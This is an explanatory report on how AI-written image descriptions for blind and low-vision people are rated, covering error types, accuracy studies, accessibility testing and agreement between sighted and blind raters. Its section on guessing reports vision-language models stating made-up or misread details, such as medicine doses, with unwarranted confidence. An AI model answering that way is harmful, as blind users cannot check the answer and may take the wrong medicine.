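# Who can judge AI image descriptions: blind and low-vision users, sighted raters, and the errors a screen-reader user cannot see

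## Image descriptions and what a rating of one can measure

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or too little to rely on for a given task. Many now use descriptions written by AI models to learn what is in a photograph, on a package or on a web page. To find out how good these descriptions are, developers and researchers collect ratings from BLV people, sighted people or other AI models. What a rating measures depends on who gives it and what information the rater has.

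### How a description reaches its reader

On a web page or in a document, an image's description is its alt text, which an author attaches to the image in the source code. A screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille, reads the alt text out when the user reaches the image. Many images have none. *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (Stangl, Morris and Gurari, 2020) cites a 2017 study in which 20% to 35% of images on popular websites lacked a description, and a 2018 study in which only 0.1% of images on Twitter had alt text. Companies have since begun to generate alt text automatically. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) is wary of this trend. Its report *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) lists Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office among the places where AI now writes alt text.

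Blind and low-vision people use phone apps to get descriptions of the physical world. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images, and 77% used Be My AI to identify products, while 70% used Microsoft's Seeing AI. The user takes a photo, hears a short description and can then ask questions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, built a research app that works the same way, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app sent the model the photo with an instruction to describe it in one sentence and skip anything obvious to a blind person. With each follow-up question, it sent the photo again, along with the whole conversation so far.

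GPT-4o is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model typically cuts the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and places these lists in one sequence with the words of the instruction. From that sequence it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Suppose a photo shows a blurred dose, and the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 50% and the digit 6 a probability of 45%. If it picks 8, the user hears "8" in the same voice as the rest of the description and has no way of knowing that 6 was almost as likely.

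### Fabrication, misreading and omission

A photographed medicine label might show the name of a drug, the strength "6 mg" and the line "Take one tablet a day with food". If the description gives the strength as 8 mg, that is a misreading, because it gets wrong something that is on the label. If it adds an expiry date, that is a fabrication, because the label in the photo has none. If it gives the name and strength correctly but leaves out "with food", that is an omission, at least for a reader who needs to know how to take the tablets.

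Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, apply much the same distinctions to AI transcription of handwritten prescriptions. Human annotators first record what each field contains and how legible it is. The scorer then counts a fabrication when a model fills in a field that is blank on the page, and a miss when it leaves blank a field that a human could read. A wrong value in a field that has content loses credit for correctness. The researchers keep these scores separate because the errors have different consequences, and they point out that a dose of 500 in place of 50 looks to a pharmacist exactly like a correct reading.

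Studies categorize errors differently. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count any information without matching visual evidence as a hallucination, including a misread seat number as well as an object that does not exist. A "hallucination rate" from one study is therefore not comparable with a "fabrication rate" from another, and neither measures omissions.

The label is a realistic case. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of the 86 respondents (45%) said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. AI had given one respondent completely different medicine names from those on the packet. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found wrong dosages in their data, including confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg.

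Garg and colleagues also asked how often each type of error occurs, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing critical information had the highest rating, 3.82, and completely made-up captions had the lowest, 2.66. These ratings cover only the errors that people know about. Someone who wants to know the colour of a lipstick will notice if the description leaves it out, but may never find out if the description gets it wrong.

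### Accuracy, usefulness and plausibility

A description is accurate if what it says is true of the image, and useful if it gives this reader what they need for their purpose. Its plausibility is how believable it is to someone who cannot compare it with the image. People tend to call all three "quality", but a description of the medicine label can easily have one without the others.

"A white box with a printed pharmacy label" is accurate and believable, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know the dose. AFB gives a real example, the caption "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass", which may well be true but is close to useless.

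An inaccurate description can still be useful, depending on what the reader is doing. Suppose a medicine box is wrongly described as "8 mg tablets, take one a day with food", which is just as believable as the correct version. This is worse than no description for deciding how many tablets to take, but it is enough to tell the box apart from a box of eye drops.

Now suppose the description correctly gives 6 mg, but the reader has taken 8 mg for years and does not know that the doctor has just lowered the dose. The reader needs exactly this information but may well dismiss it because it sounds like a mistake.

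Each of these judgements requires something different from the rater. To judge accuracy, a rater needs the image and enough sight to make out what it shows. Sometimes that is not enough. The annotators who worked with Garg and colleagues searched online for pictures of products they were unsure about, and dropped photos they remained unsure about. A rater also has to decide whether a question can be answered from the image. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues treat "Is the cat asleep or awake?" as answerable from their example photo and "What emotion is this cat feeling right now?" as unanswerable.

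A rater needs to know the reader's situation to judge how useful a description is. Stangl and colleagues interviewed 28 BLV people about images in seven kinds of source, from news sites to online dating, and found that what people want from a description varies with the source and the surrounding context. One respondent to Garg and colleagues complained of descriptions that captured everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour. A sighted rater who had the photo and the description, but didn't know what that person wanted to find out, would have little reason to mark the description down.

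A rater needs only the text and what they already know to judge whether a description is plausible. AFB asks readers to imagine a picture of three people in suits at a funeral, with a caption about a group of people smiling at a party. A rater could not detect that error from the caption alone.

A rating scale separates these judgements only if it is designed to. Participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76. The satisfaction score mostly reflects usefulness, as far as participants could tell at the time, while the trust score is closer to plausibility. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the model's output with the photos. Low satisfaction often accompanied inaccurate answers, but typically when the participant already had some idea of the right answer or found out soon afterwards, as when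 a man boarded a plane with the wrong seat number.

### How often current models err

Caption accuracy depends heavily on the photo. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by BLV people, and counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. An incorrect caption might therefore contain a misreading, a fabrication or an omission. The table gives the share of correct captions.

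| Model | No quality issues (729 photos) | Any quality issue (1,130 photos) | Several issues at once (670 photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The usual problems in photos taken by blind and low-vision people are blur, bad framing and rotation, which are hard to avoid for someone who cannot see the viewfinder. The researchers kept only photos that most crowdworkers had been able to caption and in which the researchers could identify the product. Models would probably do worse on unfiltered photos.

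Accuracy also depends on what the user asks for. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected 551 diary entries from 20 BLV people over two weeks each in late 2024. Of the first descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination, but they were only one sentence long and the score ignored omissions. The participants then asked 549 questions answerable from the photos. GPT-4o gave false information in reply to 22.2% of them and declined to answer another 10.8%. Excluding the questions that got no real answer, the share with false information rises to 26%. The rate was highest for questions about text and graphics, where 54 of 156 replies (34.6%) contained something false. A likely reason is that a question about a dose or a cooking time requires the model to give a detail that a one-sentence overview can skip.

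Video is even harder. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about first-person videos, and 94% of the footage comes from visually impaired people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6. GPT-5 also graded the answers, which is some reason to doubt its lead over Gemini.

GPT-5, the newest proprietary model in these three studies, dates from 2025. Somil and colleagues tested later models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. The best, GPT-5.6, scored 68.1% for correctness overall and 57.8% on the table of medicines; Claude Opus 5 scored 61.7% and 47.1%. GPT-5.6 filled in about 7% of the fields that were blank on the page, and Claude Opus 5 about 21%. Both left blank about a fifth of the fields that were hard to read but recoverable. These results can't be treated as error rates for printed labels,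 because doctors' handwriting is much harder to read, no BLV person took the pictures, and one column of the medicine table requires the model to know the active ingredient, which the page seldom gives. But they show that newer models still fabricate, misread and omit information.

### Models that guess without saying so

*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, April 2026) describes University of Copenhagen research that found AI systems often answer without signalling that they are guessing. The article opens with a person who holds two nearly identical medicine boxes and chooses the wrong one on the AI's advice. Anders Søgaard, a Copenhagen professor and one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that AI systems give their most confident answers to the hardest questions, even when the material is insufficient.

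The article is based on a conference paper from the year before, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in Copenhagen and at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. They tested twelve models (Hildebrandt gives thirteen), all freely available and fairly small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters. They did not test the models used in the popular apps.

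The evidence on guessing comes from a test in which three of the researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that BLV people had filmed. A third of the questions were about things the videos did not show, so the only correct answer was that there was not enough information. For example, a model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel. The seven models that accept video scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on these questions, compared with 56.0% to 78.2% on questions about colour, shape and number.

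Karamolegkou and colleagues then told the models to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate. Every model improved, but most still scored 50% or less. Two improved dramatically but also gave that reply to questions they could have answered. For the medicine label, such a model would reply "Not enough information" whether the dose was blurred or clear.

The very low scores probably overstate the guessing somewhat. The instructions for writing the questions give "Is there an X in the image?" as an example and require the answer "not enough information", so a model that truthfully answered "no" may have lost marks. The test also counts failures to decline, not how confident an answer sounds, so Søgaard's remark about confidence goes slightly beyond what was measured. The central finding still holds, because telling models to admit uncertainty did not fix the problem.

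The same study found omissions in captions of images with culturally specific content. About a third of those inspected from two of the better models were accurate but generic, leaving out details such as the names of symbols or people.

A BLV reader who photographs a medicine label knows what they want from it, so they can judge whether a description is useful. But they often cannot check whether the number on the label is 6 or 8, though some people with low vision can with a magnifier. A sighted rater can check the number but may not know what the reader wanted, and so may be unable to judge usefulness. This leaves the question of what a rating from either group can validate.

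## How accessibility research tests software with disabled people

Accessibility researchers' standard way to test whether a website or app works for blind people is to ask blind people to use it and watch what happens. They developed this practice on web pages and software controls, well before AI models began to write image descriptions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, also recommends it. A W3C staff member wrote in *Discover new ways of thinking about accessibility* (2009) that the first step is to learn how disabled people use the web, and that standards come after.

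### A screen-reader usability test, step by step

Suppose a researcher is testing whether screen-reader users can order a repeat prescription on a pharmacy's website. The researcher must first decide whom to recruit, and blindness is only one criterion. W3C's *Involving Users in Evaluating Web Accessibility* recommends participants who resemble the product's intended users, such as experienced users of assistive technology for a company's internal accounting application, or novices for a public site where people apply for disability benefits. An older draft of this guidance, *Involving Users in Web Accessibility Evaluation*, explains that a beginner may get stuck because they don't know their screen reader well, while a very advanced user may know a workaround that the average user doesn't. The researcher should recruit both beginners and advanced users, since the pharmacy has customers of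 both kinds.

Accessibility studies usually have few disabled participants. Mack, McDonnell and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?*, reviewed 506 papers that two leading conferences published between 2010 and 2019. Among the papers with blind or low-vision participants, the median number of such participants was 13.

W3C suggests that an accessibility expert check the site first, so that the developers can fix any obvious barriers and avoid wasting the participants' time. Rehearsing the test also helps. *From the Lab to People's Home* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of phone apps for which a blind member of the research team played the participant in four pilot sessions. The team learned, among other things, that earphones got in the way, because a participant has to listen to the phone and the experimenter at the same time.

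The researcher then gives each participant some tasks. "Order another month of your blood pressure tablets" is a better task than "Press the order button", which gives away that there is a button and what it is called. W3C points out that a test for accessibility barriers differs from an ordinary usability test. The researcher picks tasks from the parts of the site where they expect trouble, asks the participant to think aloud and talks with them a lot during the test. The researcher also takes notes more on errors and the barriers behind them than on how long a task took or how satisfied the participant was.

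A screen reader announces the elements of a page one at a time, for example "Your prescriptions, heading" or "Log out, button". If the order button is an image with no alt text, the participant may hear only "button". They might press it to see what happens, go back to the top of the page to look for something better, or give up. The researcher notes what the screen reader announced, what the participant tried and whether the order went through.

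Observing how blind people use software can be difficult. Lee and colleagues ran their test in the homes of 12 blind people, with one camera on a laptop facing the participant and another in smart glasses the participant wore. On average, the glasses fully captured the participant's interaction with the phone in 58.7% of video frames, compared with 3.7% for the laptop. The glasses captured less for participants who were born blind, because these participants tended to turn an ear towards a sound, which pointed the camera elsewhere.

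After the sessions, the researcher counts the problems. If five of eight participants get stuck at the unnamed button, the researcher records five instances of one problem. The researcher also judges how severe each problem is and looks for its cause, which may lie outside the website. When someone has trouble using a page from the keyboard, W3C suggests considering the page's code, the browser, the assistive technology, the user's knowledge of these tools, and whether the design would confuse anyone.

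### What users find that other methods miss

W3C's main argument for involving users is that they run into problems that checking against standards misses. In an example from the older draft, a developer who knows that images need alt text describes a search icon as a line drawing of a dark green magnifying glass that leads to the search page. Anyone who watches a screen-reader user work through that page will realise that "search" would have been enough. The long description is accurate, so comparing it with the image would not reveal a problem, and it takes a user to show that it isn't very useful.

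In a video, W3C adds that teams are more motivated when they understand how their work affects people's lives, and that the resulting products work better for people with and without disabilities. In its guidance, W3C warns that one blind person, for example, may not know how other blind people use the web, and advises against generalising from a couple of participants. It also says that user testing alone cannot establish that a website is accessible, so it wants developers to check their sites against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) too, its list of requirements for web pages.

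*Is Your Web Page Accessible?* (Jennifer Mankoff, Holly Fait and Tu Tran, 2005) compared a laboratory study with blind users to an automated checker, reviews by web developers with and without a screen reader, and a remote test by blind users. Of these alternatives, the combined reviews of several developers with a screen reader were the most consistent, and tended to find about half of the known problems. The remote test was one of the least effective methods, although the testers were blind. This suggests that how a test is run matters as well as who takes part, and that much of the value of a laboratory test comes from the researcher who watches and asks questions.

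The problems sighted people have with a website are a poor guide to the problems blind people have. Petrie and Kheir (2007), in *The relationship between accessibility and usability of websites*, studied two websites with six blind and six sighted people and found that only about 15% of the problems were common to both groups. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because even two groups of six sighted people would not run into exactly the same problems. On one of the websites, the blind participants also rated the problems significantly more severe.

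The same study suggests that finding a problem may be harder than judging its severity. Petrie and Kheir report that researchers and participants agreed about how severe the problems were. Neither group's ratings agreed significantly with the priorities in published guidelines, so a developer who fixed problems in the guidelines' order might well have left the worst ones until last.

Guidelines also leave out many problems. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, had 32 blind people carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. WCAG 2.0, the version then in force, covered only 50.4% of them. W3C has since added requirements, so the share covered may be higher today.

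### How often other people stand in

Many researchers nevertheless test with other people, or with nobody. Mack and colleagues counted how often papers used a proxy, which they define as someone who speaks in a disabled person's place about that person's thoughts, preferences or behaviour. Of the 477 papers with user studies, 38 (8%) used proxies, and 32 of these also had disabled participants. These figures allow for at most six papers with proxies but no disabled or older participants, yet the paper elsewhere mentions 18. The proxies were mostly caregivers or specialists, such as therapists and teachers.

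This 8% covers all disabilities, so it does not estimate how often sighted people stand in for BLV people. Proxies were most common in research on autism, at 7 of 31 papers. Mack and colleagues also define proxies narrowly, with a separate category for studies in which non-disabled people simply try out a technology meant for disabled people.

Research on AI for blind people seems to have a considerably worse record of testing with disabled people. In *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research*, Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024) randomly sampled 100 of 648 papers that proposed such technology between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 85 showed a working system or examples of its output, but only 27 reported a test with people of any kind. Only 16 included at least one visually impaired participant, a bar the researchers call intentionally low. By these counts, the other 11 relied on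 sighted people, with or without blindfolds, though the review's text says there were five such papers. One of them tested with 20 blindfolded sighted participants.

Ahmadi and colleagues also checked whether each paper gave examples of its system failing. Of the 16 papers that tested with visually impaired people, 8 did, compared with 4 of the 11 that tested only with other people and 10 of the 73 that tested with nobody. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that failures are more likely to go unnoticed without a human study. That may be right, but careful researchers are probably more likely both to recruit participants and to report failures, and the difference between 8 of 16 and 4 of 11 could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 100 papers discussed how a failure might affect the user.

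A survey from November 2026 suggests that things have not improved much, at least for navigation aids. Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, compared 22 representative systems and found tests with confirmed BLV participants for only five. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some tests. The five studies had 82 participants, including 58 BLV people, 21 sighted people in blindfolds, and three people whose status the survey does not give. All the blindfolded people came from two studies, where they made up 16 of 36 and 5 of 10 participants.

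### Blindfolds and the reasons for proxies

Sighted people who can be blindfolded for a test are much easier to recruit than blind people. Ahmadi and colleagues object that a blindfold is temporary and does not reproduce the long-term or psychological effects of sight loss. It also gives everyone the same kind of sight loss, although people with sight loss differ widely in how much they can see and what they can do with that sight.

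Zandi and colleagues add that disabled people with years of experience develop strategies that a simulation does not reproduce. This can bias a test in either direction. A sighted person who puts on a blindfold for an hour doesn't know how to skim a page by jumping between headings, so they may report a usable website as hopeless. The same person may be delighted by a device that warns of a kerb, although an experienced traveller would already have found it with a cane. Zandi and colleagues also warn that simulation can encourage pity, and with it designs that treat users as a set of deficits.

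Blindfold tests can still be useful. Using one to check that a new device vibrates at the right moment, before a blind person relies on it near traffic, seems to me a sensible precaution for any engineer, and it doesn't require assuming what blind people need.

Mack and colleagues found that papers seldom explain why they used proxies. The reasons given were usually to spare participants effort or to get around difficulties in communication. In one study, staff told the researchers each participant's interests because some participants had trouble speaking. Blind adults can generally speak for themselves, so this reason rarely applies to them. The concern about effort applies more strongly, since researchers repeatedly recruit from the same small population.

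Mack and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether using a proxy for disabled participants is justified or merely easier. They suggest using proxies alongside disabled participants, or letting disabled participants confirm or correct what the proxies report. They also want papers to explain why they used proxies.

Another reason to involve sighted people in testing image descriptions is that they can see the image, but a blindfold removes this advantage. A blindfolded person rating the description of a medicine label can't read the label and also lacks a blind person's experience of relying on descriptions.

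### Visible and silent failures

Usability testing works for websites largely because the participant runs into the failure. A screen-reader user who hears only "button" knows that something is wrong, even without knowing what the page looks like. The researcher can see that they are stuck, and if an order doesn't go through, both of them know the task failed. The same is true of many physical devices. Zandi and colleagues mention a navigation belt that confused testers in crowded spaces when several of its motors vibrated at once, a problem that the wearers could feel but that no accuracy score would have revealed.

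Suppose the pharmacy's researcher tests an app that describes photos. A participant photographs a box of tablets and asks for the dose. The label gives 6 mg, but the model answers 8 mg. The answer sounds clear, so the participant says it is just what they needed and goes on to the next task. The researcher, who is watching the participant and not the box, misses the mistake and records the task as completed without errors.

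Recruiting more blind participants would not solve the problem of unnoticed errors in image descriptions. In a website test, each new participant may take a different route and run into something new. But if twenty blind people hear a description that misstates a dose as "8 mg", none of them can tell it is wrong unless they already know the dose or have another way to check it. Deaf viewers are in much the same position with captions, which they cannot compare with the sound.

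Some website failures also give a blind participant no sign that anything is wrong. If a fault in the code makes the screen reader skip a warning about side effects, the participant can finish the order without knowing the warning was there. A check against WCAG can catch some of these faults, which is another reason to follow W3C's advice and combine such checks with user testing. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with their own equipment, because a blind participant could have difficulty noticing when a charging cable came loose from the smart glasses.

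Wrong descriptions sometimes cause a failure the user can notice. Zandi and colleagues cite a study in which five participants had to reach for objects with help from either a detection system that ran locally on smart glasses or Meta AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. In one trial, Meta AI sent a participant to search the wrong side of the room for about four minutes. A person who reaches for a cup and finds an empty table has good evidence that the description was wrong. Researchers can therefore expose some errors by choosing tasks with a quick and harmless physical outcome. They can't test descriptions of a medicine's dose this way, because the outcome of an error might be an illness weeks later.

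Most of the practice also applies to image descriptions. Researchers can recruit BLV people with different amounts of sight and experience, and report whom they recruited. They can ask participants to photograph their own belongings for their own purposes and to think aloud about whether the description helps. This tests usefulness well and reveals many omissions. Researchers can also trace a problem to its cause, as they would on a website. A description may leave out a medicine's dose because the dose was outside the photo, the model missed it, or the app's prompt limited the description to one sentence.

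When software describes images, a smoothly completed task does not show that the product works. To find out whether "8 mg" is correct, someone has to compare it with the label. A sighted person who does this is not a proxy in the sense that Mack and colleagues use, because the number on a label does not depend on a blind person's thoughts, preferences or behaviour. Petrie and Kheir found that blind and sighted users run into different problems, which is a reason to distrust a sighted person's opinion on whether the description tells a blind reader enough, but not their reading of the number.

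## Whether sighted and blind readers rate descriptions alike

Sighted raters are much easier to recruit than blind and low-vision ones, so developers would save a lot of effort if the two groups judged descriptions alike. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) asked both groups the same questions about the same descriptions. The ratings agreed moderately well, except on length. But the descriptions were human-written, and probably few were false.

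### A comparison on Wikipedia images

The researchers paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles. A photo of a church, for example, appeared with the opening paragraphs of the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted crowdworkers then described the images for people who could not see them, without any advice on what to include. Each writer saw the finished description in place of the image and could revise it. This produced 272 descriptions, averaging about 25 words, and both groups rated 68 of them.

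The raters read the article text and the description, and then answered five questions on five-point scales:

- How good is the description overall?
- How well does it help you imagine the image?
- How well does it capture the relevant information?
- How much irrelevant information does it add? (A higher score meant less.)
- How well does the image seem to fit the article?

Of the 16 BLV participants, seven were totally blind, three were nearly blind, five could perceive only light and one had low vision. Each of them rated 17 descriptions, and each description received four BLV ratings. The 59 sighted participants answered twice. They first had only the article and the description, as a BLV reader would. Then they saw the image next to their earlier answers, which they could keep or change. The second time, they skipped the question about imagining the image, because it makes little sense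 with the image in view.

The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each description and calculated how strongly the two sets of averages correlated. A correlation of 1 means that one set rises in a straight line with the other, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Kreiss and colleagues give these correlations between BLV and sighted ratings:

| Question | Before sighted raters saw the image | After they saw it |
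|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | about 0.5 | 2% lower |
| Imagining the image | about 0.5 | not asked |
| Relevant information | above 0.6 | 2% lower |
| Irrelevant information | about 0.5 | 2% lower |
| Fit with the article | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Kreiss and colleagues conclude that seeing the image made no qualitative difference. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with sighted raters only, reports that sighted ratings matched BLV ratings slightly better after the raters saw the image. The 2022 figures show the reverse, but both differences are tiny.

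Before the image appeared, both groups had the same information, so different preferences, different experience or chance must explain why the correlations were only moderate.

There are two reasons to be careful about the conclusion that the image made little difference. First, the sighted raters had their earlier answers in front of them, and people tend to stick to answers they can see. Second, the image did matter for one question, fit, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.67. Fit is the only one of the five questions that is about the image itself. A BLV reader has to judge from the description whether a photo of a church belongs in an article about roofs, while a sighted person can see that the roof is barely visible.

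### Context and length

Kreiss and colleagues also tested which answers predicted a blind or low-vision participant's overall rating. Relevance and ease of imagining the image had almost the same weight, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42 in a regression that included both. The sighted ratings showed the same pattern. This matters because a rater who doesn't know where the image appeared can judge how vividly a description evokes it, but not whether the description captures the relevant information.

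One of the images shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture on a pedestal in the foreground. A crowdworker who saw it in the article on gazebos described a hexagonal gazebo with a dome-like roof. That description suits the gazebo article but not the article on sculpture, although it is equally accurate in both. A BLV reader of the sculpture article might notice the problem, because the description doesn't mention a sculpture. In an article about parks, nothing would suggest that anything was missing. In *What’s in an ALT Tag?*, Muehlbradt and Kane (2022) had six blind people and their sighted partners write and judge captions together, because neither can easily judge a caption alone.

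Context seems to matter even more to BLV raters than to sighted ones. Kapur and Kreiss (2024) report this in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, where they further analyze the same ratings and use them to test automatic scores.

The two groups differed most clearly over length. BLV participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length alone explained 15% of the variation in their ratings (a correlation of about 0.39). Sighted ratings showed no significant correlation with length. Kreiss and colleagues suggest that sighted people may have absorbed the common advice to keep alt text short. Both groups thought that longer descriptions contained more irrelevant material, but the link was stronger for sighted raters (a correlation of −0.47, against −0.28 for BLV raters). BLV participants apparently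 accepted some irrelevant detail to get the other information in longer descriptions.

Sighted and BLV readers may differ less over length than the 2022 study suggests. For *ContextRef*, sighted crowdworkers rated 204 descriptions written by Wikipedia editors, and their overall ratings rose with length (a correlation of 0.27). Kreiss and colleagues attribute the change from the 2022 result to the larger amount of data. That is plausible, because the 2022 study had only 68 descriptions. At that size a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak preference among sighted raters. Together, the two studies suggest that both groups prefer longer descriptions and that BLV readers prefer them more strongly. They don't show that padding a description would help, since people who write more may also look at the image more carefully.

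### Too few errors to disagree about

The 2022 study cannot show whether the two groups would rate a false description alike. Kreiss and colleagues asked the sighted participants to flag false statements, but do not report how many they flagged. They also describe asking this before showing the image, when participants could catch only statements that conflicted with the article or common sense.

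*ContextRef* gives a rough idea of how many of the 68 descriptions in the earlier study might have contained wrong information. In *ContextRef*, at least one rater flagged possibly wrong information for 25 of the 204 images (12%), and more than half of the raters did so for only 6 (3%). Some of these complaints were about spelling, or about an image that did not belong in the article. At the same rates, at least one rater would have flagged about eight of the 68 descriptions, and a majority would have flagged about two. By comparison, GPT-4o gave false information in reply to 22.2% of the answerable questions in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues.

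The same data help explain why seeing the image made so little difference. In *ContextRef*, raters scored the flagged descriptions lower than the others after seeing the image, but not before. So seeing the image changes a sighted person's rating mainly when the description is wrong. If nearly all 68 descriptions were right, seeing the image would have changed the ratings little.

If a description of the medicine label gives the dose as 8 mg instead of 6 mg, a BLV reader who wanted the dose might well rate it 5 out of 5. A sighted rater might do the same before seeing the photo, then change the rating to 1. A study with only a couple of such cases among 68 could still report a decent correlation between the groups. The results of Kreiss and colleagues are therefore evidence that BLV and sighted people value similar things in accurate descriptions, but hardly evidence about descriptions from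 a model that fabricates or misreads.

### Charts

A study of chart descriptions found a sharper disagreement between blind and sighted readers. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) collected 582 descriptions of bar charts, line charts and scatter plots, and sorted the 2,147 sentences in them into four levels of content. The examples below follow those in *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written chart descriptions.

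| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | The horizontal axis gives the number of people, the vertical axis film genres |
| 2 | Statistics | Sales reached a peak of 500 units |
| 3 | Trends and patterns | Carbon emissions swung widely over the decade |
| 4 | Context and explanation | A recession caused the sharp fall in world trade |

Lundgard and Satyanarayan then had 30 blind and 90 sighted readers rank descriptions at the different levels by usefulness, for a total of 3,600 ranked descriptions. Both groups generally preferred the middle levels but differed sharply on the lowest and the highest. *VisText* (2023), a dataset of chart captions built on this model, summarises the difference by saying that sighted readers typically prefer the higher levels, while blind readers are split on whether levels 1 and 4 are useful.

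A sentence about a chart's axes tells sighted readers nothing they can't already see, so they can easily forget that a blind reader may need it. *VisText* cites an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers described the structure of charts in too little detail for blind readers, even with instructions and guidelines. People who leave out these details when writing descriptions are unlikely to rate a description higher for including them.

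Lundgard and Satyanarayan advise writers to focus on trends and statistics for blind readers. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that blind and visually impaired readers prefer a combination of levels that begins with level 1, and that too much context tends to hinder them. The advice and the finding are compatible, because a reader may have little use for a description that covers only the axes and still want to hear about the axes first.

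Level 4 also complicates accuracy checks. A sighted rater can read the peak of 500 units off the chart, but cannot tell from the chart whether a recession caused the fall in trade. To check that, a rater needs to know the subject or look it up, which a blind rater can do just as well.

### How groups can correlate and still disagree

Suppose a developer wants to choose between two models, one that writes short descriptions and one that writes long ones. BLV and sighted raters score both models on three photos, with these invented averages:

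| Photo | Model | BLV average | Sighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipt | Short | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Blurred receipt | Long | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Street corner | Short | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Street corner | Long | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Box of tablets | Short | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Box of tablets | Long | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The BLV and sighted averages correlate at 0.89, much higher than any correlation Kreiss and colleagues found for overall quality. Yet the two groups rate different descriptions highest on every photo. Averaged over the three photos, BLV raters give the long model 3.17 and the short one 2.67, and sighted raters give the reverse.

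The correlation is high because both groups rate the description of the receipt low and that of the box of tablets high, and the gap between those ratings is much larger than the half-point between the models. But the developer already knows that blurred photos are hard to describe. The developer needs to know the difference between the models, and the sighted raters get that wrong each time.

Correlation also ignores any constant difference between the groups. If sighted raters scored every description one point higher than BLV raters did, the correlation would be 1, but a developer who released a model once its average sighted rating reached 4 would release it too early, when the BLV average was only 3. A study of whether sighted raters can replace BLV raters for a particular decision should report how often the two groups make the same choice and how far apart their averages are. The pattern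 in the table could easily occur given the actual correlation of about 0.5 and the known disagreement over length.

### What four ratings can resolve

With only four BLV ratings per description, chance has a large effect on each average. If ratings of the same description have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their average is 0.5 (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, or 1/√4). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an average of 3.5 is compatible with a true value from 2.5 to 4.5, which is half the range of the five-point scale.

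Comparing two descriptions is even harder. If a different set of four people rates each one, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, and the averages have to differ by about 1.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference would need about 63 raters for each description. Fewer are needed if the same people rate both, because each rater's strictness then affects both scores.

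These limits apply to single descriptions. Across all 68 descriptions, Kreiss and colleagues had 272 BLV ratings, enough to detect the effects of relevance and length. But those ratings came from only 16 people, and a different 16 might have had somewhat different tastes.

Chance also weakens correlations, so the two groups may agree more closely than the measured correlations indicate. Suppose the true average ratings also vary across descriptions with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each group supplies four ratings per description. Two groups with identical tastes would then show a correlation of only about 0.8, and a measured correlation of 0.5 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.6.

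BLV samples are small because the population is small, recruitment depends on advocacy organisations, logistics are difficult and participants tire, according to *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026). In the 2022 study, most BLV participants took 1.5 to 2.5 hours because they also answered open-ended questions, while most sighted participants took 20 to 30 minutes. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) used an even smaller sample, drawing criteria for good descriptions from six BLV participants and validating them with four.

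Sighted ratings are plentiful, but many are careless. In *ContextRef*, Kreiss and colleagues excluded 190 of 358 crowdworkers (53%) for failing an attention check. The check showed workers a description identical to the visible caption, and those who said it added a fair amount of information failed.

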